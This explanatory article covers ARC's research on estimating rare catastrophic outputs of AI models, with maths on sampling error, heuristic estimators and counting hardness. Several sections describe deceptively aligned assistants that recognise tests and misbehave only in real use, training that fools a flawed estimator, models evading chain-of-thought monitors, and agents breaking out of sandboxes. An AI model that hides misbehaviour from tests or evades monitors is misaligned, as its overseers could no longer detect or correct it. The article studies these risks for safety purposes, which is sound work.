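# Can an estimate of an AI system's misbehaviour be as well informed as the system or the training that produced it?

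## What is being estimated, and what would "competitive" mean?

Low probability estimation is the problem of estimating how often a machine learning model will produce a certain kind of output when that output is too rare to turn up in tests. AI safety researchers study it because a developer can test an AI system for months, see nothing wrong, and still not know whether the chance of a disaster is one in a billion or zero. Much of the theory comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on making AI systems act as their developers intend. In general, accurate estimates would take too much computation, so in 2024 ARC stated a weaker hope, that an estimate might use as much information as the AI system itself has, or as the training process that produced it had. ARC calls an estimate that meets such a standard "competitive".

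### The catastrophe probability

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) introduces the problem with an imaginary engineering assistant, a model M that takes a project description x and returns a suggested action, M(x). The assistant should never suggest an action that leads to large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. A second program, the catastrophe detector C, examines the suggested action and returns 1 if it would lead to such harm and 0 otherwise. "Catastrophic" here covers only behaviour that must never occur in the real world, such as destroying all life on Earth, and excludes lesser harms such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian.

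The inputs come from a stated distribution D. It might describe the requests of ordinary users, or the work of a red team, a group whose job is to look for inputs that make the system misbehave. A red team's way of working is itself a random process that produces inputs, so it defines a D even if the team never hits on a catastrophic one. The catastrophe probability is then

P(C(M(x)) = 1), where x comes from D.

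An estimator is an algorithm that takes a description of the model and of its inputs and returns a number for this probability.

With unlimited time, somebody could calculate the catastrophe probability exactly by running M on every possible input and adding up the results. This is because M and C are programs, D has a formal definition, and any randomness inside M can count as part of the input. The only difficulty is the amount of computation required. ARC assumes that C has a reasonable chance of catching every real catastrophe (a large assumption), that a useful M exists which never triggers C, and that running C on every output would take too much computation once M is in use. If C could be run on every output, a developer could simply block whatever it flags.

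The mathematics works whether or not C has anything to do with harm. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) let C be any formal yes-or-no property of the output, and in their experiments the "catastrophe" was a small language model ranking one particular word fragment first. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses the same setting. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) still describes a plan to build an estimator of this kind and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

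### What sampling can measure

The obvious estimator is sampling, also called simple Monte Carlo. One draws N inputs from D, runs M and C on each, and reports the fraction that C marked 1. This requires no understanding of M and works very well for common events.

If p is the catastrophe probability, each run yields 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A single result therefore has variance p(1−p), and the average of N results has standard deviation √(p(1−p)/N). Dividing by p gives the relative error, which is about 1/√(Np) for small p. *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) rearranges this formula to show that a relative error of δ requires N = 1/(pδ²) samples.

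Suppose that p is one in a billion and the budget is a million runs. Then Np is 0.001 and the relative error is about 32, or 3,200%. About 999 in every 1,000 such experiments will contain no catastrophe and give an estimate of 0. The remaining one will contain a single catastrophe and give an estimate of one in a million, which is a thousand times too high. Estimating p to within 10% would take about 100 billion runs. A million runs also can't distinguish this system from a much safer one. Wu and Hilton give the example of probabilities of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻²⁰, where the sample average on any ordinary budget is almost always 0 for both.

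Whether 0 is a good answer depends on the measure of error. Absolute error is the distance between the estimate and p, so an estimate of 0 is off by only a billionth. Relative error divides that distance by p, so the same estimate is off by 100%. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) gives the standard reason for preferring relative error: when p is tiny, an estimate is meaningful only if its error is small compared with p.

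Wu and Hilton score their estimators by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q. A correct estimate scores 0. If the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and the estimate is 10⁻¹⁰, the squared absolute error is only about 10⁻²⁰, but the ratio score is about 206. Swapping the two numbers makes the estimate far too low and raises the score to about 10⁹⁰. This heavier penalty for underestimates suits safety work, where false reassurance is usually worse than a false alarm.

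Even a one-in-a-billion chance of misbehaviour can matter. Hilton (2025) argues in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, that the probability can rise a great deal under distribution shift, when the inputs a system receives in use differ from those its developers tested. People who search for ways to break a system will find inputs that no random user would type. Volume also matters, because a system that handled a billion requests a day from D would produce a one-in-a-billion event about once a day.

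Importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. One draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the event more likely, then multiplies each result by the ratio of the input's original probability to its new one, which keeps the average correct. *Safe Start* (2026) notes that in favourable settings the necessary sample size grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, rather than in proportion to 1/p as in simple sampling. But somebody has to find the catastrophic inputs first. Wu and Hilton observe that this is at least as hard as the search in adversarial training, where one looks for inputs that cause bad behaviour and trains the model on them. If the search finds none, the importance-sampling estimate will probably be 0 too.

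### Reasoning from the internals

The alternative is to work out the probability from the structure of M and C. In a hypothetical example from the Alignment Research Center, C represents each action as a point in some space and flags it as catastrophic only if it lies too far out in 20 particular directions at once. For each direction, an analyst finds a feature inside M (a recognisable pattern of activity) that pushes the action out that way, and each feature is active one time in 100. Multiplying the 20 probabilities gives an estimate of (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰.

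Direct sampling would need about 10⁴⁰ runs to produce a single such event. Yet 10,000 runs are enough to measure each feature's rate to within about 10%, and if those errors are unrelated, the product of the rates will be off by only about half its value. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, an account of its work in 2025, gives a similar but smaller example, in which C returns 1 only if three conditions all hold, each true one time in a million. Roughly 3 million runs yield an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ for the probability that C returns 1.

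This kind of reasoning can reveal the risk of an event that no tester knows how to trigger. Hilton imagines a model that behaves normally until it infers from the documents in front of it that the year is 2032. Testers may be unable to forge documents convincing enough to trigger the bad behaviour. But an algorithm that examined the model's internals might find three neurons, one responding to the president's name and the others to other details, and that the bad behaviour follows when all three fire. It could then estimate the probability of that combination without seeing a single example of it.

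Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, describe the rule that justifies the multiplication in these examples. When nothing is known about how two events are related, the rule is to estimate the probability of both as the product of their separate probabilities, and to revise the estimate if a relation is found. The mathematician Terence Tao had stated essentially the same rule in 2012. The rule can give an estimate where no proof is available. For example, a random whole number up to some large L is prime with probability of about 1/ln L, so the rule predicts about L/(ln L)² pairs of primes that differ by 2. Mathematicians have found relations between x and x + 2 that raise this estimate by about 30%, and the corrected formula appears to agree with the data, although nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs.

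The risk is a relation that nobody has pointed out. The same calculation predicts just as many pairs of primes that differ by 1, with the same confidence, but one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano and colleagues also work through a small logic circuit in which two gates share an input. Treating the gates as unrelated gives a 30/64 chance that the circuit outputs 1, but the true value is 16/64.

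Estimates of a neural network's output can go wrong in the same way. The Alignment Research Center describes a network whose first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function h(x). The second layer computes h(x) again and checks that the two results agree. They always do, so the network always outputs 1. An estimator that models one layer at a time, and doesn't record how the first result was computed, treats the two results as separate coin flips and returns 0.5.

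For rare events the error can be far larger. If the 20 features in the engineering assistant all responded to the same cue, they would fire together, and the true probability would be one in 100 where the estimate was 10⁻⁴⁰. No one could detect this error from the estimate alone. Christiano and colleagues state that such probabilities express only the uncertainty due to chance and leave out the possibility that a new consideration will overturn them. The estimate's value therefore depends on how much of the relevant structure went into it.

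### From heuristic estimators to three standards

Christiano and colleagues, all at ARC, proposed to turn this style of reasoning into a program. Their "heuristic estimator" takes a formal description of a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. It most resembles a proof checker, but a proof checker gives no verdict until someone supplies a valid proof, whereas a heuristic estimator always returns a number and revises it as arguments come in. In later writing, ARC prefers the term "mechanistic" to "heuristic" and describes an explanation, written π, that gives the estimator information about a model's structure and need not be readable by humans.

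The 2022 paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have. One is that irrelevant arguments should not change its estimate. Its authors knew of no estimator with all six. They deliberately left out a seventh property, that every new argument should bring the estimate closer to the truth. Suppose three unknown numbers are each either +1 or −1, and we estimate their sum as 0. A proof that the first is +1 moves the estimate to 1. If the other two are −1, the sum is −1, so the valid proof has moved the estimate further from the truth. A well-informed estimate can still be wrong in a particular case, which is one reason to assess how informed it is separately from how accurate it is.

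ARC took up that question in an appendix to its 2024 post, under the heading "Main hope". It granted that accurate estimates are infeasible in general, since even counting the solutions of certain simple logical formulas (the problem known as #3-SAT) is too hard. But it proposed that an estimate could still be good enough if it was competitive with the AI system or with the training process. Its 2025 work added a third standard, being competitive with sampling, and each of the three involves a different comparison.

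An estimate would be competitive with the AI system, M, if it reflected all the information M has that is relevant to how M will behave. For example, if M has information showing that it will one day receive a particular input and act catastrophically on it, the estimate has to reflect that information too.

To be competitive with the training process, an estimate must use all the information that training used to select M, and must take a comparable amount of compute. ARC imagines a procedure that starts by treating M as an untrained network with random weights, then updates the estimate in parallel with training until it includes everything that shaped the finished model.

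Whether a mechanistic estimate is competitive with sampling depends on how their errors compare when both use the same amount of compute. "Mechanistic" has no formal definition yet, but it means that the estimator deduces its answer from the model's structure, without assuming that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour.

Competing with sampling is a testable stand-in for competing with the training process. Researchers can calculate the error of sampling, but they can't yet write down "all the information by which training selected M" in order to score an estimator against it. ARC connects the two standards with a conjecture, the matching sampling principle, that a mechanistic estimator can match sampling if it has a suitable explanation of the model. One version of the conjecture also requires a procedure running alongside training to find that explanation in comparable time. *Estimating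 the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), an ARC paper on a simple type of neural network, contains the stronger conjecture that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure if it has the record of how training or some other process selected the model's parameters.

Matching sampling is only a loose stand-in, particularly for rare events. With far fewer than 1/p samples, sampling nearly always returns 0, so a program that always prints 0 would do about as well. The Alignment Research Center expects a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling on every network to do much better than sampling on highly structured networks, such as trained ones. Comparing an estimator with sampling also takes D as given. If M predicts that it will receive an input that D almost never produces, the estimator and the sampler can give nearly identical estimates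 for D and both miss a catastrophe on that input.

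## Why would a less informed estimate fail as a safety argument?

A low catastrophe probability is reassuring only if a dangerous system would have received a higher one. A program that prints 10⁻⁴⁰ for every system will print it for the dangerous ones too. Anyone who relies on an estimate therefore has to defend an argument of this form:

1. The estimate for this system is low.
2. If the system were disposed to act catastrophically, the estimate would have been high.
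3. So the system is probably not disposed to act catastrophically.

"Disposed" means that under some conditions the system would deliberately take a catastrophic action, even if those conditions have never come up. Anyone can check premise 1 by running the estimator. Premise 2 concerns a system that the developer may not have, so the estimate can't confirm that premise. Support for it has to come from knowing how the estimator works and what information it uses.

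An example with made-up numbers shows how much the safety argument depends on premise 2. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new system is dangerous, and that the estimator always returns a low number for harmless systems. If it also returns a low number for 1% of dangerous systems, a low estimate cuts the chance of danger from 10% to about 0.1%. If it returns a low number for half of them, the chance falls only to about 5%. If it returns a low number for all of them, the chance stays at 10%, however low the estimate is.

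An estimate has to be competitive because a less informed one can miss what makes a system harmful. Suppose a system has learned that a certain kind of document never appears in tests, and acts harmfully only when given one. An estimate that doesn't account for this will be low, and it would be just as low for a harmless system. Similarly, if training produced a mechanism for recognising tests, an estimate that leaves out that mechanism can't distinguish this model from one without it.

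A safety argument needs only the information that separates dangerous systems from harmless ones, but nobody can say in advance which information that will be. An estimate that used all the information available to the system or its training would include it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes that whenever a model sometimes decides to act catastrophically, some information would let an estimator notice this. ARC has not proved this claim about how deliberate behaviour arises.

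### Two assistants with the same clean record

In an example with invented numbers, a developer has two engineering assistants with the same architecture. One is benign and suggests a doomsday device only by accident, with probability 10⁻³⁰ per input. The other is deceptively aligned, meaning it has harmful aims but behaves well while it believes it is being trained or tested. Only once in 10¹² test inputs does it mistake a test for real work and suggest the device. The developer runs a million tests on each assistant and sees nothing wrong.

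Sampling gives 0 for both, as it usually does for events this rare. The lack of failures rules out a catastrophe probability above three in a million with 95% confidence, but that bound is 3 million times higher than the rate at which the deceptive assistant slips.

An estimator that treats the weights as random returns the average catastrophe probability of all networks with this architecture, almost all of which produce gibberish. If one piece of gibberish in 10¹⁰⁰ described a working doomsday device, the estimator would return 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for both assistants. That could be the correct average over random networks, but training did not pick either assistant at random. The Alignment Research Center calls an estimate made this way for a trained network "terrible".

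A fully informed estimator would find the mechanism the deceptive assistant uses to judge whether an input is a test, and work out that this mechanism errs on one in 10¹² inputs from D. It would also find that the assistant chooses a harmful plan whenever it concludes that nobody is testing it. The estimator would therefore put the probability of a harmful plan on an input from D at about 10⁻¹². Its estimate for the benign assistant would stay near 10⁻³⁰, because that assistant has no such mechanism.

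| | Benign assistant | Deceptively aligned assistant |
|---|---|---|
| True probability on test inputs | 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻¹² |
| Sampling, a million runs | 0 | 0 |
| Estimator that treats the weights as random | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| Fully informed estimator | about 10⁻³⁰ | about 10⁻¹² |

The fully informed estimator can't get its answer by observing the test-recognising mechanism as it runs. In a million runs on test inputs, that mechanism would output "test" every time and appear infallible. Sampling a part of the model fails for the same reason as sampling the whole. The 2026 overview from the Alignment Research Center, which gives one researcher's view of the agenda, rules out such inferences for every component. For instance, if two neurons' activations rise and fall together on 100 samples, a mechanistic estimator is not allowed to treat that pattern as general.

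Inspecting the parts one at a time is also not enough. A single neuron can't be deceptively aligned, so an analyst who checked each neuron separately would clear them all and miss the deception, which depends on how they interact. The overview's author wants to break a model into pieces that are individually harmless and can't combine to cause a bad outcome. One way to approach this is to build the estimate from simple terms that the estimator has no reason to think are correlated.

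A catastrophe probability of 10⁻¹² may be falsely reassuring, because it applies to inputs that the deceptive assistant almost always recognises as tests. The probability could be close to 1 on real work, which the assistant would usually recognise as real.

An assistant could be dangerous even if it can't tell tests from real work at all. The Alignment Research Center points out that a system usually spends much longer in use than in training, so it could act catastrophically at a constant rate too low to show up in training but high enough to matter later. If the rate were 10⁻¹² per input, a billion training inputs would have a one in a thousand chance of revealing the behaviour, while a trillion inputs in use would have about a 63% chance of triggering it. "Low" in premise 1 therefore has to mean low by the standard of benign systems.

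### How rough the estimate can be

In the example, the developer could set a threshold of 10⁻²⁰ and treat any system with a higher estimate as suspect. The estimate for the deceptive assistant could then be nearly 100 million times too low, and the estimate for the benign one nearly 10 billion times too high, and both would still be classified correctly. The safety argument needs far less precision than an insurer would need to price the risk, because it only has to separate deliberate catastrophe from accidental catastrophe.

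The Alignment Research Center expects a deceptive system to act catastrophically much more often than a benign one, because catastrophic actions are complex. A working plan for a doomsday device, for example, has many parts that must fit together, and a system is very unlikely to produce all of them by chance. A deceptive system sometimes produces them deliberately. The estimator therefore only has to detect that the model might act catastrophically on purpose under some conditions. It doesn't have to calculate how often a benign model would do so by accident.

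This reasoning is strongest for outputs that are close to random, which a capable assistant's are not. A benign assistant that knows a lot of engineering might design something terrible because it misread a request or because a user disguised the project's purpose. Such accidents could be far more common than the complexity of the action suggests. The gap would then be narrower, although a deceptive model might still stand out.

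An estimator can still work if it misjudges how often the test-recognising mechanism fails, but not if it misses the mechanism. An estimator that missed it would give the deceptive assistant about the same estimate as the benign one, which is 18 orders of magnitude too low.

Even a perfect estimator can fail to distinguish a deceptive system from a benign one, because it estimates how often the catastrophe detector C returns 1, and C may be wrong. If C detected only one in 1,000 of the deceptive assistant's harmful plans, the measured probability would fall from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁵ and still be far above 10⁻³⁰. The Alignment Research Center accepts that the comparison fails if C has no chance of detecting some catastrophic actions and the deceptive system can identify them. The system can then choose those actions and look exactly like a benign one.

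False alarms can also make the two assistants' estimates nearly equal. If harmless suggestions from either assistant triggered C once in a billion inputs, both estimates would be about 10⁻⁹, and the deceptive assistant's extra 10⁻¹² would barely change its estimate. ARC identifies this problem too, and compares it to how slightly altered pictures can fool image classifiers.

### Training against the estimate

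The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to use the estimator during training as well as to audit finished models. The developer first changes the input distribution D to raise the estimate, which shifts D towards situations where the model is more likely to act catastrophically. The developer then changes the model's weights to lower the estimate on that D, and repeats both steps. In a simple version from ARC, D is a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), and the developer adjusts its mean and covariance.

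Unlike ordinary adversarial training, training a model to lower its estimated probability of misbehaviour doesn't require anyone to find an input on which it misbehaves. The estimate can also guide training when misbehaviour is too rare to show up in tests. After a small change to the weights, the misbehaviour rate in a million test runs would almost certainly still be 0, but a good estimate might fall from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹³. If the estimate varies smoothly with the weights, the developer can calculate which changes would lower it fastest.

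But training lowers the estimate, and a flawed estimate can fall while the danger stays the same. Suppose the model acts catastrophically whenever it sees a certain cue, which appears in one input in 10¹², and a single feature inside the model detects the cue. An estimator that treats all features as unrelated correctly returns 10⁻¹². Training could lower this number by removing the behaviour, but it could also add a second feature that detects the same cue and make the behaviour depend on both. The estimator would then multiply the two rates and return 10⁻²⁴, which is below the 10⁻²⁰ threshold, even though the model would be as dangerous as before.

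Adjusting D might expose the trick, since both features would fire often if the cue became common. But a developer who can build a D that produces the cue often would also find the problem by plain sampling, and estimators are most useful for cues that nobody can produce on demand.

Training therefore needs a stronger version of premise 2 than an audit does. An estimator that wrongly clears one dangerous model in 1,000 might be acceptable for a one-off audit of a model that was trained without it. But if a developer keeps retraining and checking until the estimate is low, and every attempt produces a dangerous model, there is a 63% chance that one will pass within 1,000 independent attempts. Gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, would probably need fewer attempts, because each step moves the weights in a direction that lowers the estimate.

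When an estimate is used for an audit, premise 2 has to hold for the models that training would have produced anyway. Once a developer trains against the estimate, the premise has to hold for models that training selected because their estimates were low. The estimator's flaws then help shape the model, so an estimate that is competitive with the training process has to account for them too. In its 2026 overview, the Alignment Research Center therefore asks for an "adversarially robust estimator", one that stays reliable when models are trained against it.

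The same overview explains why the finished weights may not contain enough accessible information for this. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond how it responds to inputs. If a model's weights were scrambled this way, an estimator that studied only the weights would learn no more than a tester could. ARC proposes to get around this by watching training and recording each structure as it forms, but whether anybody can do that efficiently is still an open question.

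Developers already face a version of this problem with chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a monitor reads the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before acting. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI advises against letting automated graders see this reasoning during training, because models might then learn to evade the monitor. OpenAI is trying to protect this source of evidence by keeping it out of training, whereas ARC's plan would use its main source of evidence in training and can only work if the estimator withstands being used this way.

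### What laboratories rely on instead

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks.) OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

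The guidelines rest on alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express. Under the guidelines, developers should attack their own sandboxes (the sealed environments where models run) to find the gaps, and a live monitor should be able to pause a run before it causes harm. Developers should also track whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block progress. The guidelines do not cover deployment. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi lists OpenAI's proposed ways of measuring alignment, including offline evaluations, backtesting and worst-case stress tests. He considers the list a great improvement on current practice, but doubts that doing all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

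Much of this evidence supports a different conclusion from ARC's argument. Containment and monitoring are meant to limit the damage even if a system is disposed to act catastrophically, so they don't depend on showing that it isn't. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it relies heavily on security and sandboxing during research. Sandboxes also fail, and OpenAI concluded that it should not depend on them alone after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July.

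The case that a model has no harmful disposition rests mainly on its observed behaviour. The argument is that the model behaved well in tests and would have behaved badly if it were dangerous. This has the same form as ARC's argument, with test results in place of the estimate. The second claim is false for a deceptively aligned model, and for any other model whose behaviour depends on what it infers the test is for.

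Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found evidence of that dependence when they compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. The models worked on long tasks and came across warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the tests than in real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was measuring. Telling a model only that it was in a test did not change its performance significantly, but telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted its performance substantially, in opposite directions.

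If anything, these models looked worse in tests than in use, so the results are not evidence of deceptive alignment, which would make a model look better in tests. But the results still weaken the inference from test behaviour to real behaviour, since a model's guess about the purpose of a test can change the result. More capable models may also be better at spotting tests. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, a news report on a December post by OpenAI, describes how stronger models notice signs of an artificial environment and adjust to what they think the developers expect.

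OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which AI agents search for ways to make a model misbehave. Fixed tests cover only known risks. OpenAI's earlier *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that a model built for long tasks failed during internal use in new ways that existing tests had not captured. The company paused access and built new tests from those failures. Adversarial audits can find unknown problems, but, as RBC-Ukraine notes, they don't show how often those problems occur in real use.

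Outside assessors are starting to examine the same kinds of evidence. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four of them in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers. It will test the claims that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

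The claim about detectable reasoning serves as premise 2, because it would make the absence of alarms informative. Its weak point is that a model might be able to plan subversion without writing the plan down. Another assessor, Goodfire, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. This is the part of the work closest to what ARC has in mind, though its main purpose is to monitor and debug training runs.

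A competitive estimate would add a number for how often a model would act catastrophically on inputs from a stated distribution D, including in ways that no test had triggered. It could also support a claim about the model's disposition without assuming that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Containment would still matter, since the estimate could be wrong.

No laboratory is known to use such an estimate in a safety case. Neither OpenAI's guidelines nor Apollo's claims call for one, and the tools to produce it don't exist. The 2026 overview from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) lists what is missing: estimators that work on many kinds of model, a way to detect structure during training and pass it to those estimators, a method for handling real-world inputs, and a mathematical definition of the behaviour to reward. According to the overview, ARC does not yet fully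 understand even one non-trivial example of detecting and using structure.

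## If accurate estimates are out of reach, what is left to aim for?

The results showing that accurate estimates are out of reach come from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. They are easiest to state for logical formulas. A variable such as x₁ is true or false, and a literal is a variable or its negation, written ¬x₁. A clause joins up to three literals with "or", so it is true if at least one of them is true. A 3-CNF joins clauses with "and", so it is true only if every clause is true.

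3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a 3-CNF has a satisfying assignment, which is a choice of true or false for each variable that makes the formula true. #3-SAT is the problem of counting those assignments. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, so dividing the count by 2ⁿ gives p, the probability that a random assignment satisfies the formula. Estimating p is a small version of estimating a catastrophe probability, with assignments in place of inputs and "true" in place of "catastrophic".

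### How much accuracy is affordable

Estimating p to within a small absolute error takes relatively few samples. By a standard bound, about 18,500 random assignments put the sample average within 0.01 of p with 95% confidence, however many variables the formula has. The number of samples needed for an absolute error of ε is proportional to 1/ε².

Exact counting is at the other extreme. *Approximate Model Counting* (2023) credits the computer scientist Leslie Valiant with showing in 1979 that counting a formula's satisfying assignments exactly is #P-hard. #P is the class of problems of counting how many candidates pass a quick test, and a problem is #P-hard if solving it efficiently would let us solve every problem in the class efficiently.

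Estimates of rare events need a small relative error, but achieving one is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as solving any yes-or-no problem whose "yes" answers a computer can check quickly. If an estimator always had a relative error below 100%, its estimate would have to be 0 for a formula with no satisfying assignments, where p is 0, and above 0 for any other formula. Checking whether the estimate is 0 would therefore solve 3-SAT. Lecture notes from MIT extend the argument to estimators that use random numbers and fail up to a quarter of the time.

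A looser tolerance doesn't help. An estimate guaranteed to be within a factor of a million of p must still be 0 exactly when p is 0, so it would also solve 3-SAT. The developer in the example of the two engineering assistants could accept an estimate nearly 100 million times too low, but no efficient estimator can guarantee even that accuracy for every program unless 3-SAT can be solved efficiently.

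Estimating the number of solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, studied restricted kinds of formula, including some for which it is easy to tell whether a satisfying assignment exists. For most of these kinds, even approximating the number of assignments is intractable. *Self-reducible with easy decision version counting problems admit additive error approximation* (2016) covers a broad class of counting problems whose yes-or-no version is easy. For these problems, an estimate with an absolute error of ε takes time proportional to 1/ε², but a general method with small relative error would overturn a standard belief about NP.

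These results carry over to neural networks. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) proves that counting the inputs on which a network violates a safety property is as hard as #3-SAT. The proof turns a formula into a network whose unsafe inputs match the formula's satisfying assignments one for one. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) gives a similar proof for networks whose values are restricted to two levels.

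Marzari and colleagues also wrote an exact counting algorithm, which keeps splitting the input space until every piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. For a toy network with two inputs, it found 8,951 violations on a grid of 10,201 points. The algorithm is impractical even for moderately large networks.

These proofs concern the worst case. They rule out an efficient method that works on every formula or network, but many particular ones are easy, and a good guess may be possible where a guarantee isn't. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) takes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits, and asks how likely it is that the first 128 bits, read as a number, exceed the last 128. There is probably no short proof that the probability is even between 1/3 and 2/3. But the components of SHA-256 turn random, unrelated inputs into random outputs, so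 treating each component's inputs as random and unrelated gives an estimate of 1/2.

### Guessing the number of solutions

The Alignment Research Center illustrates this kind of guess with a formula that has five variables and three clauses:

(x₁ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ x₄) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ x₃ ∨ ¬x₅) ∧ (x₂ ∨ ¬x₄ ∨ x₅)

Here ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". Each clause fails only if all three of its literals are false, which has a probability of 1/8. If we presume the clauses are independent, we estimate p to be (7/8)³, or about 0.670. In fact 20 of the 32 assignments satisfy the formula, so p is 0.625.

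The estimate is too high because no assignment breaks two of these clauses at once. An assignment can break the first clause only if x₃ is true, and the second only if x₃ is false. The first and third clauses conflict in the same way over x₄, and the second and third over x₂ and x₅. Each clause therefore rules out 4 assignments that the others allow, for a total of 12. Treating the clauses as independent implies some overlap between the failures, so the estimate counts too few assignments as failing.

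One refinement is to treat the clauses as independent only after fixing m, the number of variables that are true. This helps when most literals have the same sign, because an assignment with many true variables will then tend to satisfy many clauses together. The first clause fails when x₁ and x₄ are false and x₃ is true, which leaves m − 1 true variables to place among the other n − 3. Its probability of holding is therefore

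1 − (n−3 choose m−1) / (n choose m),

where "n choose m" is the number of ways to pick m things from n. (The formula printed in ARC's post gives the probability that all three literals hold, which is much smaller.) Multiplying the three clauses' probabilities for each m, then averaging over m according to how many assignments have that many true variables, gives a new estimate of p.

For ARC's formula, the result is again 0.670 to three decimal places. The formula has five plain literals and four negated ones, which leaves little imbalance for the refinement to use. The refinement does better on a formula of the same size without negations, such as (x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₄) ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₅). Assuming independence gives 0.670 here too, but conditioning on m raises the estimate to 0.762, closer to the true value of 0.781.

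A poor assumption can't cause much error with only three clauses, but it can with more constraints, as *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) shows by estimating the number of valid Sudoku grids. A grid must satisfy 27 constraints, one for each row, column and 3 × 3 box. Treating them all as independent gives an estimate of about 0.00003 grids. Starting from grids whose boxes are already valid, and treating only the rows and columns as independent, gives about 15,000. The true number is about 7 × 10²¹. The second estimate is several hundred million times larger than the first but still far too low, because it leaves out some of the ways the rows and columns constrain one another.

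### The right average for the wrong formula

The independence assumption is false for ARC's formula, but it gives the exact average satisfaction probability, (7/8)³, for a family of related formulas. The family consists of the 2⁹ = 512 formulas that keep ARC's variables in place and make each of the nine literals either positive or negated.

In the proof, Neyman considers one assignment at a time. For any assignment, a random choice of signs makes all three literals in a clause false with probability 1/8. The signs in different clauses are independent, even though the clauses share variables, so the assignment satisfies all three clauses with probability (7/8)³. This holds for every assignment, so the average over assignments is also (7/8)³.

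Of the 512 formulas in the family, 96 have 20 satisfying assignments, 192 have 21, 128 have 22 and 96 have 23. ARC's formula is one of the 96 with 20, the fewest. The estimate of 0.670 is what we would give if we knew only that the formula was drawn at random from the family.

The family serves as a reference class, meaning that we treat the formula as a random member of it. Any formula belongs to many possible reference classes. A formula with three clauses, for example, belongs to the set of all such formulas and to the set containing only itself, whose average is the exact answer that would take too much computation to find. Useful reference classes are narrower than the first set and broader than the second.

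Neyman's regression method combines several of them. For each variable, it averages the satisfaction probability over the formulas in the family that agree with the given one on that variable's signs. In ARC's formula, x₂ appears negated in the second clause and plain in the third, so either value of x₂ satisfies exactly one of these clauses. The other clause then holds only if at least one of its two remaining literals is true, which has probability 3/4. The first clause holds with probability 7/8, so the average for x₂ is 3/4 × 7/8 = 21/32, or about 0.656. The same reasoning gives 21/32 for x₃, x₄ and x₅. Since x₁ appears only once, its sign is uninformative and its average stays at 343/512, or about 0.670.

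Neyman compares these averages to the forecasts of several experts, each of whom knows the signs of one variable. The signs of different variables are unrelated across the family, so the best linear estimate simply adds up the experts' adjustments:

estimate = (family average) + sum over variables of (that variable's average − family average).

For ARC's formula, four variables each lower the estimate by 7/512, which brings it to 315/512, or about 0.615, much closer to the true value.

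| | ARC's formula | Formula without negations |
|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.625 | 0.781 |
| Clauses independent | 0.670 | 0.670 |
| Conditioned on the number of true variables | 0.670 | 0.762 |
| Regression on each variable's signs | 0.615 | 0.752 |

Neyman tested the regression on 10,000 random formulas with ten variables and five clauses, and it explained 78% of the variation in p. But it can also give impossible estimates. Suppose a formula has 40 clauses and 60 variables, and each variable appears once plain and once negated, in different clauses. Each variable lowers the estimate by 1/49 of the family average, so all 60 together bring it below zero, to about −0.001.

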